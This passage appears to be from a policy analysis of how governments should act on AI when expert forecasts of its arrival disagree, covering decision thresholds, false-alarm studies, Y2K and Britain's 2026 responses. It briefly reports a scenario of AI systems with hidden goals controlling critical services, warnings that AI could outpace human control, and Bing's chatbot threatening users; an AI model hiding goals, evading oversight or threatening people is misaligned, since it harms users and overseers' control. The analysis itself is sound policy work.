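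Regret is still useful for showing how bad each kind of mistake would be. It is a poor way to choose between policies when the forecasts disagree but all fall on the same side of the threshold for acting.

### When waiting for a warning is better

The government could also wait and pay for the measure only if it sees a warning. Let *w* be the chance that, if the event is coming, a warning arrives in time. The government then pays 15. Without a warning, it loses 50. If there are no false warnings, the average cost of waiting is

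*p* × (15*w* + 50 × (1 − *w*)).

Acting now costs 15 for certain. If the event has a 35% chance of happening, waiting is cheaper when *w* is above about 20%. If the chance is 50%, *w* must be above about 57% for waiting to be cheaper. At 20%, acting now is never the better choice, and even an unreliable warning makes waiting better than ruling the measure out.

False warnings make waiting less attractive. Suppose the event has a 35% chance of happening and the government would wrongly see a warning in one of every five cases where no event was coming. For waiting to be as good as acting now, a true warning would have to arrive in time in about 36% of the cases where the event was coming, compared with 20% if there were no false warnings.

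A warning comes "in time" if it leaves long enough to carry out the measure, which is also what Mosca's inequality requires for replacing encryption. Six months' warning is too little for a measure that takes two years. Ord thinks the uncertainty about AI will probably last until the events are already happening, when only blunt, hurried responses will be possible. The AI Futures Project put the chance of a large AI-driven speedup below 4%, then concluded less than three months later that it had happened.

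The government also has to respond to the warning. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI systems have passed professional exams and reached other milestones that would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier, but that no single one changed policy dramatically. People argue about what a milestone means even after AI has reached it. If a warning has a 60% chance of coming in time and the government has a 50% chance of acting on it, *w* is only 30%. That justifies waiting if the event has a 35% chance of happening, but not if it has a 50% chance.

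For this reason, Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers that reopen a decision, but are wary of triggers that set off an automatic response. They suggest reassessing plans when AI can independently complete software projects that last several weeks, or when it does more than half of AI research.

Spending a little now can make waiting safer. Suppose the government spends 2 units on testing AI models and drafting emergency rules, and this raises *w* from 30% to 80%. At a 50% chance of the event, the average cost of waiting falls from 19.75 to 11, or 13 including the preparation. Taking the full measure immediately costs 15, so waiting is cheaper with the preparation but not without it.

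### Testing a policy when nobody trusts the odds

*Robust decision making*, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, starts with a proposed policy instead of a forecast. Analysts simulate the policy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for the conditions that make it fail, change it to cope with them, and test it again. Water agencies in the American West have used the method to plan for an uncertain future climate.

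A small version needs only the threshold formula. Suppose the chance of the event could be anything from 5% to 60%, and the loss averted anything from 20 to 100 units. The 2-unit measure can fail to be worthwhile only if the chance is below 10% and the loss averted is below 40 units. The 15-unit measure is not worthwhile if the chance is below 15%, even if it averts 100 units, or if it averts less than 25 units, even if the chance is 60%. An analyst might therefore recommend taking the 2-unit measure now and specifying what would trigger the 15-unit one.

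Sarma and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI, though they do not run a simulation. They recommend developing the expertise to test AI systems, ways of tracking progress, and forums for international coordination, whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. They want security rules to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. Even help for workers needs early preparation, because expanding unemployment insurance or retraining can take years of legislative and administrative work. They admit that on the shortest timelines much of this preparation would come too late.

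Critics of robust decision making object that somebody has to choose the range of futures. If the range above had started at 1%, the cheap measure would have looked worse. Counting the futures in which a policy succeeds also treats all the futures as equally likely, which is itself a forecast. A policy that does tolerably well in every future may do much worse than another in the futures most experts expect. Sarma and colleagues raise the related problem that the mere possibility of catastrophe can justify almost any amount of precaution.

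Defenders of robust decision making reply that they bring probabilities back at the end. Once they know which conditions would make a policy fail, they ask how likely those conditions would have to be for them to choose another policy, which is again a threshold. The method is therefore most useful when people disagree about many things, including what the measure will achieve. When they disagree only about *p*, as in the example, the simple formula is enough.

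### Why faster AI might call for slower adoption

The threshold treats a measure as a single yes-or-no choice. Economists have also modeled how quickly a society should adopt a risky technology while it learns about the danger.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some of the sectors using it would then be unable to switch back. In the model, a sector should adopt the technology once the immediate gain exceeds the yearly chance of a disaster, multiplied by the chance that the sector couldn't switch back and by what it would lose if it couldn't.

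In their main example, the chance that a disaster will ever come starts at 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the technology would then be stuck with it, and the yearly damage would be one to five times what they produce with it. Output grows by 2% a year with the old technology. If the new one would raise that to 2.6%, society should take about 40 years to adopt it everywhere, and if it would raise growth to 3.8%, almost 60 years.

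In this model, faster progress favors slower adoption because more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so relatively little is lost by a short delay. But solving the model's equation shows that the first sectors should switch earlier with the faster technology, after about 9 years instead of about 18. The most dangerous sectors then have to wait much longer.

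The model also shows that years without a disaster settle a disagreement slowly. With these numbers, someone who starts at 50% would need about 28 years without a disaster to come down to 20%. If Erdil's and Kokotajlo's figures were for this kind of disaster, two years without one would barely change the gap between them.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the damage is smaller than the technology's benefits, faster growth favors faster adoption. The same may be true if regulation can prevent misuse. The model includes no foreign rival, and the technology improves at the same rate however few people use it, so it offers little guidance on whether to pause development. It also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology.

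Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, consider a regulator who can learn by testing but does not know how risky each developer thinks its own system is. A tax therefore cannot fully correct the developers' incentives. They propose that the regulator either allow immediate release or require a limited trial, then use the trial's results to approve or withdraw the system. This helps when forecasts are split because the regulator doesn't have to decide who is right before the trial begins.

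### How much risk to accept and how much to spend

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones studies how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting in return for faster growth. He supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, and tries extinction risks of 1% and 2% a year, which he says are made up. In one version, each doubling of a person's consumption adds the same amount to their well-being. If the yearly risk is 1%, society should then use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer but accepting a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. If the risk is 2%, it should not use the AI at all. Two experts who disagree only about whether the yearly risk is 1% or 2% could therefore recommend opposite policies.

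Values matter just as much. If the benefit of extra consumption shrinks faster, so that there is a limit to how much wealth can improve a life, the answer at 1% falls from 40 years to four and a half. In a second model with the same limit, the largest one-time risk worth taking for 10% growth is about 5%. If AI would also halve death rates, the acceptable risk rises to 29%, because the benefit of longer lives does not shrink in the same way. Jones leaves out the option of delaying AI until it is safer, which could make much of this risk unnecessary.

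Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes AI development as given. American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per person (roughly $85,000). How much to spend then depends on how far spending reduces the risk. Jones's main case assumes a 1% risk over ten years that no amount of spending could cut below 0.5%. Spending a full year of national output would cut it to 0.75%. The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of output every year for a decade, which would cut the risk to 0.67%.

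| Extinction risk without spending | Best yearly spending, share of output |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |

A government can spend any amount, so experts who disagree about the risk will often recommend different budgets instead of opposite decisions. The model gives no weight to future generations, so it does not depend on the controversial view that their interests should dominate policy. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism’s Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes.

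The weakest assumption is how much safety the money would buy. For the United States, 15.8% of output is more than $4 trillion a year, and nobody has shown how to spend even a tenth of that on making AI safer. If spending were one-fifth as effective as Jones assumes, the best amount in the model would be zero. In 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in about a third of them. A government has to choose one amount without knowing which simulation is closest to reality, so the average is not a recommended budget. The results are a reasonable argument for spending more where there is evidence that it works, and for funding research on what works.

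### Planning for early and late arrival

Ord recommends planning for a wide range of dates instead of choosing between short and long timelines. The people who disagree are well informed and come from different fields, so anyone who makes a narrow forecast has to assume that most of them are wrong. Many are also very uncertain themselves. Ord's own forecast is for AI that doubles the pace of science and technology and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. His median date is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three to 100 years away.

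Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast implied a 28% chance that transformative AI would arrive during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later still. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have had a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one. Ord also warns ministers against picking whichever plausible date they prefer. He compares those who do to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

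Ord wants governments to prepare more for early arrival, when the world would be least ready. But he suspects that people already working on AI risk give too little attention to projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or training students. He sees about a 20% chance that transformative AI will come within five years, so a five-year project keeps about 80% of its value. It is worth choosing if it would achieve at least 1.25 times as much as a quick project that helps whether or not AI comes that soon. Someone who thought the chance was 50% would need it to achieve twice as much.

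Others accept the wide range but think most effort should still go to the early years. If AI arrives late, many more people will have time to work on the problem, and they will know more about the systems. Work done now therefore matters most if AI arrives early. If the chance of early arrival is 35%, and an hour of work is worth three times as much in that case, early arrival accounts for 3 × 35 = 105 units of value and late arrival for 65. About 62% of the work's expected value then comes from the less likely case. Ord acknowledges that work on AI safety and governance is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and that this can outweigh the risk of a slow project finishing too late.

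The strength of the objection depends on how quickly extra work on early arrival stops being useful. The hundredth team writing emergency plans for 2028 will add less than the first, and at that point a slower project may be a better use of people. It also depends on whether measures designed for an early arrival do harm if AI comes late. Ord gives the example of American limits on chip exports to China. They may slow Chinese AI for several years, but by 2035 they could have pushed China into building a stronger chip industry of its own. He says the White House considered this danger when it drafted the limits but was focused on shorter timelines.

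A government can usually prepare for both early and late arrival of the technology, while an individual researcher may have to choose. It can pay for model testing that will be ready in 2027 and for doctoral students who will finish in 2032. But it has to choose if a measure that helps in one case would do damage in the other, as the export limits might.

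## What it costs to act too early or too late

To use the threshold formula, a government needs to know what a measure will cost and how much harm it would prevent if the danger is real. People who claim that acting late is usually worse than acting early, or the reverse, tend to rely on a few famous stories. The European Environment Agency has published studies of more than a hundred cases, but the way its authors chose them limits what they can show.

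### Counting late warnings and false alarms

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published *Late lessons from early warnings*, a set of studies of 14 hazards that people had taken seriously too late. It dates the first credible warning about radiation to 1896 and about asbestos to 1898. *Twelve late lessons*, the editors' summary of the studies, found that effective action had often come many years or decades after the warning, and in some cases more than a century after. The editors had also asked each author about the costs and benefits of what governments did or failed to do. This was the hardest question to answer, partly because most of the authors were technical experts and not economists.

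The agency chose these cases because people had acted too late, so the cases could not show how often early action is a mistake. The editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a review in the agency's second volume (2013), Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts. They found 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation, most of them from a handful of works.

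They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. Here are the totals from their list of verdicts:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
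| Critics looked at only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would add another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The false alarms were the warning label on the sweetener saccharin, the 1976 swine flu program, the long American reluctance to allow irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned. The disease did return but did little damage, probably because the weather was different.

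Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are "few and far between" and that fear of them should not prevent justified precautions. PreventionWeb, a United Nations website on disaster risk, carried an announcement that called precaution "nearly always beneficial" and cited the four cases out of 88.

The review does not support that claim, because its 88 cases are a list of complaints. Of those complaints, 4, or about 5%, met the definition, but the share of all precautions that prove unnecessary could be higher or lower. To estimate that share, researchers would need to draw regulated risks at random and judge whether the rules for each were needed. Some researchers have built a representative sample of 100 risks to compare American and European regulation, but they scored how strict the rules were, not whether they were needed.

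The number of false alarms also depends on the 32 unsettled cases. If regulators had acted in all of them and none of the risks turned out to be real, there would be 36 false alarms instead of four. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticized an earlier version of the review for using questionable criteria to classify many highly uncertain risks as real. The 2013 list, for example, includes the flavoring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although American regulators classify it as generally safe.

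The definition also leaves out most overreactions, because it depends on whether a risk exists, not on whether the response was proportionate. A ban that cost billions and removed a tiny but real risk would not count as a false alarm.

Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the full list so that others can. Their review better supports the narrower point that critics of regulation have often chosen poor examples. In 39 of the 88 cases, the risk was real or nobody had regulated it. The critics' examples included global warming and damage to the ozone layer.

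### The year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might read 2000 as 1900. The date of the problem was known, but experts disagreed about how much would fail. The research firm IDC estimated that the world spent about $308 billion preparing, including $134 billion in the United States. Very little went wrong when the day came, but that would have been true whether the repairs had worked or the danger had been small.

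Comparing countries should help separate these explanations. Italy, South Korea and Russia had done far less than the United States or Britain. Western governments expected so much trouble in Russia that several advised against traveling there. Yet all three countries had hardly any more problems than those that had spent heavily. The Australian economist John Quiggin and other critics concluded that much of the spending had been unnecessary.

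But the low-spending countries differed in other ways. Russian power stations and railways relied less on computers. Companies everywhere used software from American suppliers, who had already corrected it, so some of the American spending protected Italy too. Countries that started late could also learn from others which equipment was safe to leave alone. The comparison therefore makes the repairs look less useful than they were.

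A comparison within one country avoids some of these problems. About 1.5 million American small businesses had made no preparations. On January 3, the first working day of the year, the federal Small Business Administration received about 40 calls reporting computer trouble, which was normal. This is good evidence that small businesses could safely wait, but weak evidence about banks, which depended on much older, custom programs.

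Some errors that programmers missed were serious. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and staff wrongly told more than 150 of them that they had a low risk of having a baby with Down syndrome. In the United States, a fault in a ground system interrupted the processing of images from spy satellites.

Some repairs were clearly worthwhile, even though the effort as a whole was probably too large. Suppose a company has 100 programs and five of them will fail. Checking and repairing all 100 in advance costs $10,000 each, or $1 million. If each failure costs $40,000 to fix, waiting costs $200,000. But if one of the five handles payments and its failure would cost $5 million, waiting costs $5.16 million. The cheapest policy is then to repair the payments program in advance and the other four when they fail, for a total of $170,000. The company can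 choose this policy without knowing which programs will fail, as long as it knows which failure would be the most expensive.

### What people have measured

| Error | Cost | Example | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too early | Money | Year 2000 repairs | About $308 billion, some of it well spent |
| Too early | Delayed benefits | American limits on irradiated food | Up to $50 million a year for a tenth of poultry |
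| Too early | Advantage to large firms | EU privacy law, 2018 | A 17% rise in market concentration among websites' suppliers |
| Too early | Rules fitted to the wrong technology | First draft of the EU's AI Act, 2021 | No |
| Too early | Lost credibility | False tornado warnings | 12% to 29% more deaths |
| Too late | Irreversible harm | Dutch asbestos ban in 1993 instead of 1965 | About 34,000 lives and €19 billion |
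| Too late | Rushed measures | Destruction of British cattle from 1996 | The total cost, but not how much of it came from haste |
| Too late | Fewer options | Closure of Newfoundland's cod fishery, 1992 | Jobs lost, but not what earlier limits would have saved |

The American government withdrew permission to irradiate bacon in 1968, after studies found harm in animals fed irradiated food. The World Health Organization judged the method safe in 1981, and American regulators began to allow more uses two years later. Hansen and Tickner cite an American government estimate of the illnesses that irradiating poultry could prevent, but they point out that better hygiene could have prevented some of them, so the delay may have done less harm than the estimate implies. The United States kept its warning label on saccharin for 23 years, although Hansen and Tickner suggest that governments can quickly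 correct unnecessary rules.

New rules can favor large firms even if nobody intends it. When the EU's privacy law took effect, websites became more careful about sharing visitors' data with outside suppliers. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut the number of suppliers they used by 15% and tended to keep the biggest, especially Google, though the number had recovered by the end of the year. Their findings show that the effect is real, but an AI law would work differently, so its effect could be larger or smaller.

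A rule can also become outdated before it takes effect. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use. General-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT have no single intended use, so lawmakers had to add rules for them before passing the act in 2024.

Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes in areas with different records of false warnings. Where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people, probably because residents had learned to ignore warnings. Nobody has measured this effect for AI forecasts. If it exists, naming a year for superintelligence may make later warnings less effective once that year passes without it, even if the forecaster gave the date only a small chance.

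The asbestos estimate is unusual because it quantifies the effect of a delay. It compares the actual Dutch ban with a hypothetical one in 1965, when there was already good evidence that asbestos caused a deadly cancer. The other two cases of late action are harder to interpret. British officials said for years that beef from herds with "mad cow disease" was safe to eat. In March 1996 the government announced a probable link to a fatal human brain disease, and then had millions of cattle destroyed. Officials might have chosen to destroy the cattle even if they had had more time. In Newfoundland, lower catch limits in the 1980s might have saved the cod. By 1992 so few fish remained that Canada closed the fishery, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs.

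These figures cannot show which error is larger on average, because people chose the cases for other reasons and measured the costs in different ways. The error with the more visible costs also varies. The environment agency observes that prevention has tangible, immediate costs, while the costs of inaction are spread out and come later. Sarma and colleagues expect the reverse for AI, because a disaster would be vivid and easy to blame on poor preparation, while nobody could count the innovations that a premature rule prevented.

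Asbestos killed people decades after they breathed it in, while an AI disaster might be sudden. Budgets show the money spent on precautions, but not the benefits lost when a drug is never developed. A government that compares only the consequences it can see will therefore make different mistakes with different dangers.

### Is early preparation cheap insurance?

In 1978 the economist Talbot Page argued that regulators should be more willing to risk regulating a harmless substance than missing a serious environmental hazard, because missing the hazard is far worse. Sarma and colleagues describe the same argument for AI. If AI transforms society in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards. If the transformation comes in 2050, governments will have paid too early for people and equipment to test AI systems, but the people and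 equipment will still be useful.

The argument for caution depends on the precaution. A National Academies report on risk assessment notes that leaning toward caution assumes that precautions don't sacrifice large benefits or create serious new risks. Testing AI models roughly meets these conditions, but a general pause in AI development does not, because it could delay medical treatments and defenses against attacks that use existing AI. Sarma and colleagues add that strict rules could concentrate power in a few companies by discouraging startups and freely available models.

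Sometimes a less drastic precaution avoids the new risk. In the 1970s American scientists found that nitrites in bacon could turn into substances that cause cancer. But nitrites also prevent botulism, an often deadly form of food poisoning, so a ban might have killed people too. In 1978 regulators instead required bacon makers to use less nitrite and add an ingredient that blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year of the start of monitoring, inspectors could detect the harmful substances in hardly any bacon.

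A more basic objection is that the asymmetry can justify almost any amount of precaution. American agencies value a life at $10 million. At that rate, eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion, and reducing the chance of human extinction by one in a million is worth $80 billion. Nobody can measure such a small change, so supporters of almost any precaution could claim it. Opponents could just as easily claim that the precaution raises the risk by the same amount, perhaps by helping a less careful rival take the lead.

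This objection is much weaker against people who think the risk is large. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%, though he does not claim the figure is precise. Irving, who was chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute, expects the main disagreements to remain unresolved until it is too late to change course, and wants a pause now. Even someone who thought the risk was 5% could accept great sacrifices to halve it. But Irving's 50% does not show how much a pause would help.

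### When to wait for evidence

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors called for "evidence-based" AI policy. They argued that governments should require strong evidence of risk before adopting policies that are hard to reverse. They also wanted research on *marginal risk*, the risk that AI adds to what people can already do with existing technology. If a model gives a would-be attacker only instructions that are easy to find online, restricting it may do little good. That year California's governor, Gavin Newsom, used similar language about evidence when he vetoed a bill on the risks of advanced AI.

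Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that demands for evidence can become a reason to delay. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research long after the dangers of their products were well established. Casper and colleagues also argue that the available evidence on AI is biased, because companies choose what to disclose, some harms are hard to measure, and unprecedented harms leave no record until they happen. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and the company never published a full account of why.

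The history of mad cow disease shows the risk of citing a lack of evidence when nobody is collecting any. British scientists identified the disease in cattle in 1986, and officials relied partly on the belief that cows did not pass it to their calves. According to the European Environment Agency, researchers did not begin to test this belief until 1989, and they eventually found that cows did pass it on.

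Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they work, for example by requiring them to register a model or report an accident. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to delay substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, including outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

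This is a strong argument for measures that burden developers little, such as registration. If a developer registers a harmless model, the main loss is some paperwork. The argument is weaker for all 15 measures together. An outside risk assessment is the kind of fixed cost that David Sacks warned about, so it could favor large firms, as the EU's privacy law did. Casper and colleagues reply, correctly, that the leading developers have already promised to do much of this, but that does not help the smaller ones.

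They also point out that five of Bommasani's co-authors had business ties that the 2024 article did not disclose. Readers should have been told about those ties, and the authors disclosed business interests in a revised version published in July 2025. But a call for evidence can be sound even if the person making it benefits from delay. Tobacco is also a selected example. When biologists tested the supposed dangers of recombinant DNA, the results gave regulators good reason to relax their rules.

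By 2025 the two groups recommended many of the same policies. Bommasani and his co-authors wanted governments to encourage testing before a model's release, require major companies to disclose more about safety, and protect outside researchers. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) also proposed that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, organize regular assessments of what researchers agree on. He took the UN's climate panel as a model because it states how uncertain its findings are and lets its reports describe other interpretations.

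The main remaining disagreement is how much evidence a government needs before it imposes costly restrictions. The environment agency's editors suggested that different decisions call for different standards of proof, from a scientifically based suspicion to proof beyond reasonable doubt. It is sensible to choose the standard according to the cost of the restriction. Such a suspicion may be enough to require registration, but banning a widely used model should require much stronger evidence.

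A government has to decide whether to act on a risk even if it rejects every estimate of its probability. In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote that estimating the probability of AGI risk is "not meaningful" because there are no past data to calibrate it. They have a point, since the wording of a question changed one group's median estimate of extinction risk by a factor of 750,000. But refusing a measure that is worthwhile only when the risk is above 4% means treating the risk as lower than that, whether or not anyone writes down a number.

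Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that do not depend on such estimates. They and Bommasani argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that AI will be transformative but that people and organizations will largely determine how fast its effects arrive. They called *societal resilience*, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defense. For example, repairing insecure software protects a hospital from hackers whether or not they use AI, so it is useful even if AI progress stalls.

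Resilience still costs money, and much of it takes years to build. Stronger hospitals and better software would help against criminals who use AI, but if Irving is right about the danger, they might do little against a system more capable than the people defending them. The case for relying on resilience is therefore strongest if Narayanan and Kapoor are also right that organizations change slowly enough to give society time to adapt.

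## How governments have responded to the split over AI since 2025

Since 2025, governments with access to the same AI forecasts have chosen very different policies. Britain has tested its plans against several possible futures and warned that people could lose control of AI. The United States has tried to speed up development, the European Union has postponed some of its rules, and California has imposed duties on companies that train very large models. Officials seldom name the forecast behind a decision, and it is hard to infer reliably from the policy. For example, a government that expects superintelligence in 2028 might build data centers as fast as it can or try to stop everyone from building them.

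### Five futures without odds

In June 2026 Britain's scientific advisers gave all government departments the same five scenarios for 2030. The scenarios, set out in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), cover AI progress that slows, continues or accelerates sharply.

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Jobs | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Losses mostly in junior roles | Defenses generally keep up |
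| Open Frontier | The same | Considerable losses | Widespread misuse of freely available models |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Some losses, many new jobs | Allies share safety standards |
| Transformation Economy | The same | Large losses in office work | Systems are generally safe |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Widespread losses | Systems with hidden goals have control over critical services |

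The office wants each department to test its policies against these scenarios. Suppose an employment ministry needs three years to expand a retraining program. In Slow Burn, its existing program may be enough. In Transformation Economy, AI can do most of what a remote worker does from 2029, so the ministry would have to start expanding the program in 2026. The scenarios leave out any action by the British government so that officials can add a policy and see what it changes.

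More than 70 experts helped build the first set of scenarios in 2023. They took five uncertain factors, such as how capable AI becomes and how well countries cooperate, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. The office removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition adds a sixth factor, job losses, and includes new evidence throughout.

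The experts picked five scenarios that differed from one another rather than the most likely ones, and the office deliberately gave no probabilities. Officials can use the scenarios to see whether a plan would fail in one of them, but not to decide whether preventing that failure is worth £1 billion. Some will probably treat the five as equally likely, which would put the chance of Take-Off at 20% and the chance of a slowdown at 40%. Nobody has forecast those probabilities.

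The five scenarios also cover a limited range. Even the lowest score for capability means AI substantially better than that of 2026, so progress does not simply stop in any of them. At the other end, Take-Off begins in 2029, while the AI Futures Project expects AI to replace the best human researchers in 2027. A department that tested its plans only against these five scenarios would leave out the earliest forecast in circulation.

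The slow scenarios may already underestimate AI's progress in some subjects. In both, AI in 2030 supports scientific discoveries but cannot drive breakthroughs by itself. Five months after the office published them, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. This one proof does not rule out the slow scenarios, because they also have AI beating experts at work with checkable answers, and mathematicians can check a proof.

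The document names some of its evidence about AI progress, which is unusual for an official publication. The Government Office for Science cites METR's estimate that the 50% time horizon of leading models rose from four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase. It treated METR's data as one source among many and did not simply extend the trend to 2030.

Scenario work takes little more than staff time, so it would be worth doing under almost any forecast. The greater risk is that departments rely on old scenarios. The office developed its first set in 2023 but did not publish it until April 2025, and replaced it 14 months later.

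### Britain's testers write to the prime minister

Scenarios help officials prepare for warnings, and several people gave such warnings in the autumn of 2026. In early September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Prime Minister Andy Burnham acknowledged the risks, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. He also promised that month to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027.

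The government's first package of measures followed on October 12. In a speech that day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) mentioned "extraordinary predictions" from AI companies and their employees. He promised to take such warnings extremely seriously, but did not say in the speech which predictions he meant or how likely he thought they were. The speech is evidence that forecasts from inside the companies influenced ministers, but not that ministers adopted any of them.

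Most of the October measures would be useful however soon transformative AI arrives. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), officials would use advanced AI to look for weaknesses in government computers, after two trials had helped to find and fix more than 1,000. They would also plan for a serious incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments are used to. The government promised only to look into two other measures, possible changes to a cybersecurity bill and the collection of reports on near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses are more common than disasters, so they can show how a system fails before anyone is hurt.

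On November 29 the directors of the AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham. The institute, a research body within the science ministry, tests leading AI models, often before their release. It posted the four-page letter online as de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. On November 30 Burnham read two passages from it aloud to the committee of senior members of Parliament that questions prime ministers. One of the members present published the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

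In the first passage, the directors reported evidence that AI companies were developing models faster by using AI to build them. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go and whether AI could eventually build better AI without people. In the second, they said they believed, again with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Neither passage gives a probability or a date.

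Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reported that the institute had found the length of cybersecurity tasks AI could complete alone to be doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 in under five. That is an increase from 2.8-fold growth a year to more than fivefold, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. The institute also said that present safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

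### From "highly uncertain" to a tipping point

Burnham's words were stronger than the passages he read out. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he said that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". The directors had written only that AI *could* outrun human control. Expert advice had also lost some of its uncertainty by the time it reached President Ford in 1976, and the public in Ursula von der Leyen's speech about human reasoning. In Britain, though, the prime minister read out the experts' doubts and published their letter the day after it was written, so anyone could compare it with what he said.

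The same statement wrongly described AI as advancing "much faster than anyone expected". *AI 2027* had predicted even faster progress in 2025 than occurred. The mistake matters because a government that believes nobody foresaw a development has no reason to look for the forecasters who did.

Burnham said his view came from the institute, other national leaders and the AI companies, and that even the companies were becoming worried. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier. When critics asked the European Commission for its evidence in 2025, it had pointed only to company leaders. Burnham was considerably better placed because he could check what company leaders told him against his own testers' findings.

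He also relied on evidence from recent cyberattacks. AI had probably assisted one on the work and pensions ministry, though the investigation was still under way. Organizations had also reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Such attacks may have become more common, but victims may also have learned to look for signs of AI.

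Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and four principles for an international agreement:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quickly report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

He hopes the G20 will agree on a "Manchester Compact" based on these principles. The government's latest budget also set aside £500 million for AI testing, cyber defense and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of an earlier £200 million.

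The total of £700 million is about £10 for each person in Britain. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit, estimated that a 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the economy £1.9 billion. The spending would pay for itself if it had a 37% chance of preventing one such attack. This holds even if AI progress slows, because criminals are already using AI.

The international plan is more vulnerable if transformative AI arrives early. Leaders usually conclude G20 agreements near the end of a country's presidency, which here means late 2027, and each country would then have to carry out its promises. The AI Futures Project forecasts that AI will already be doing the leading companies' research by then.

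Britain also has little power to make companies cooperate. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute cannot compel anyone to hand over a model and depends on the companies' goodwill. Companies could therefore punish an unwelcome report by withholding their models. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) lists missing legal powers, including the powers to access models, require incident reports and stop a dangerous system. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe.

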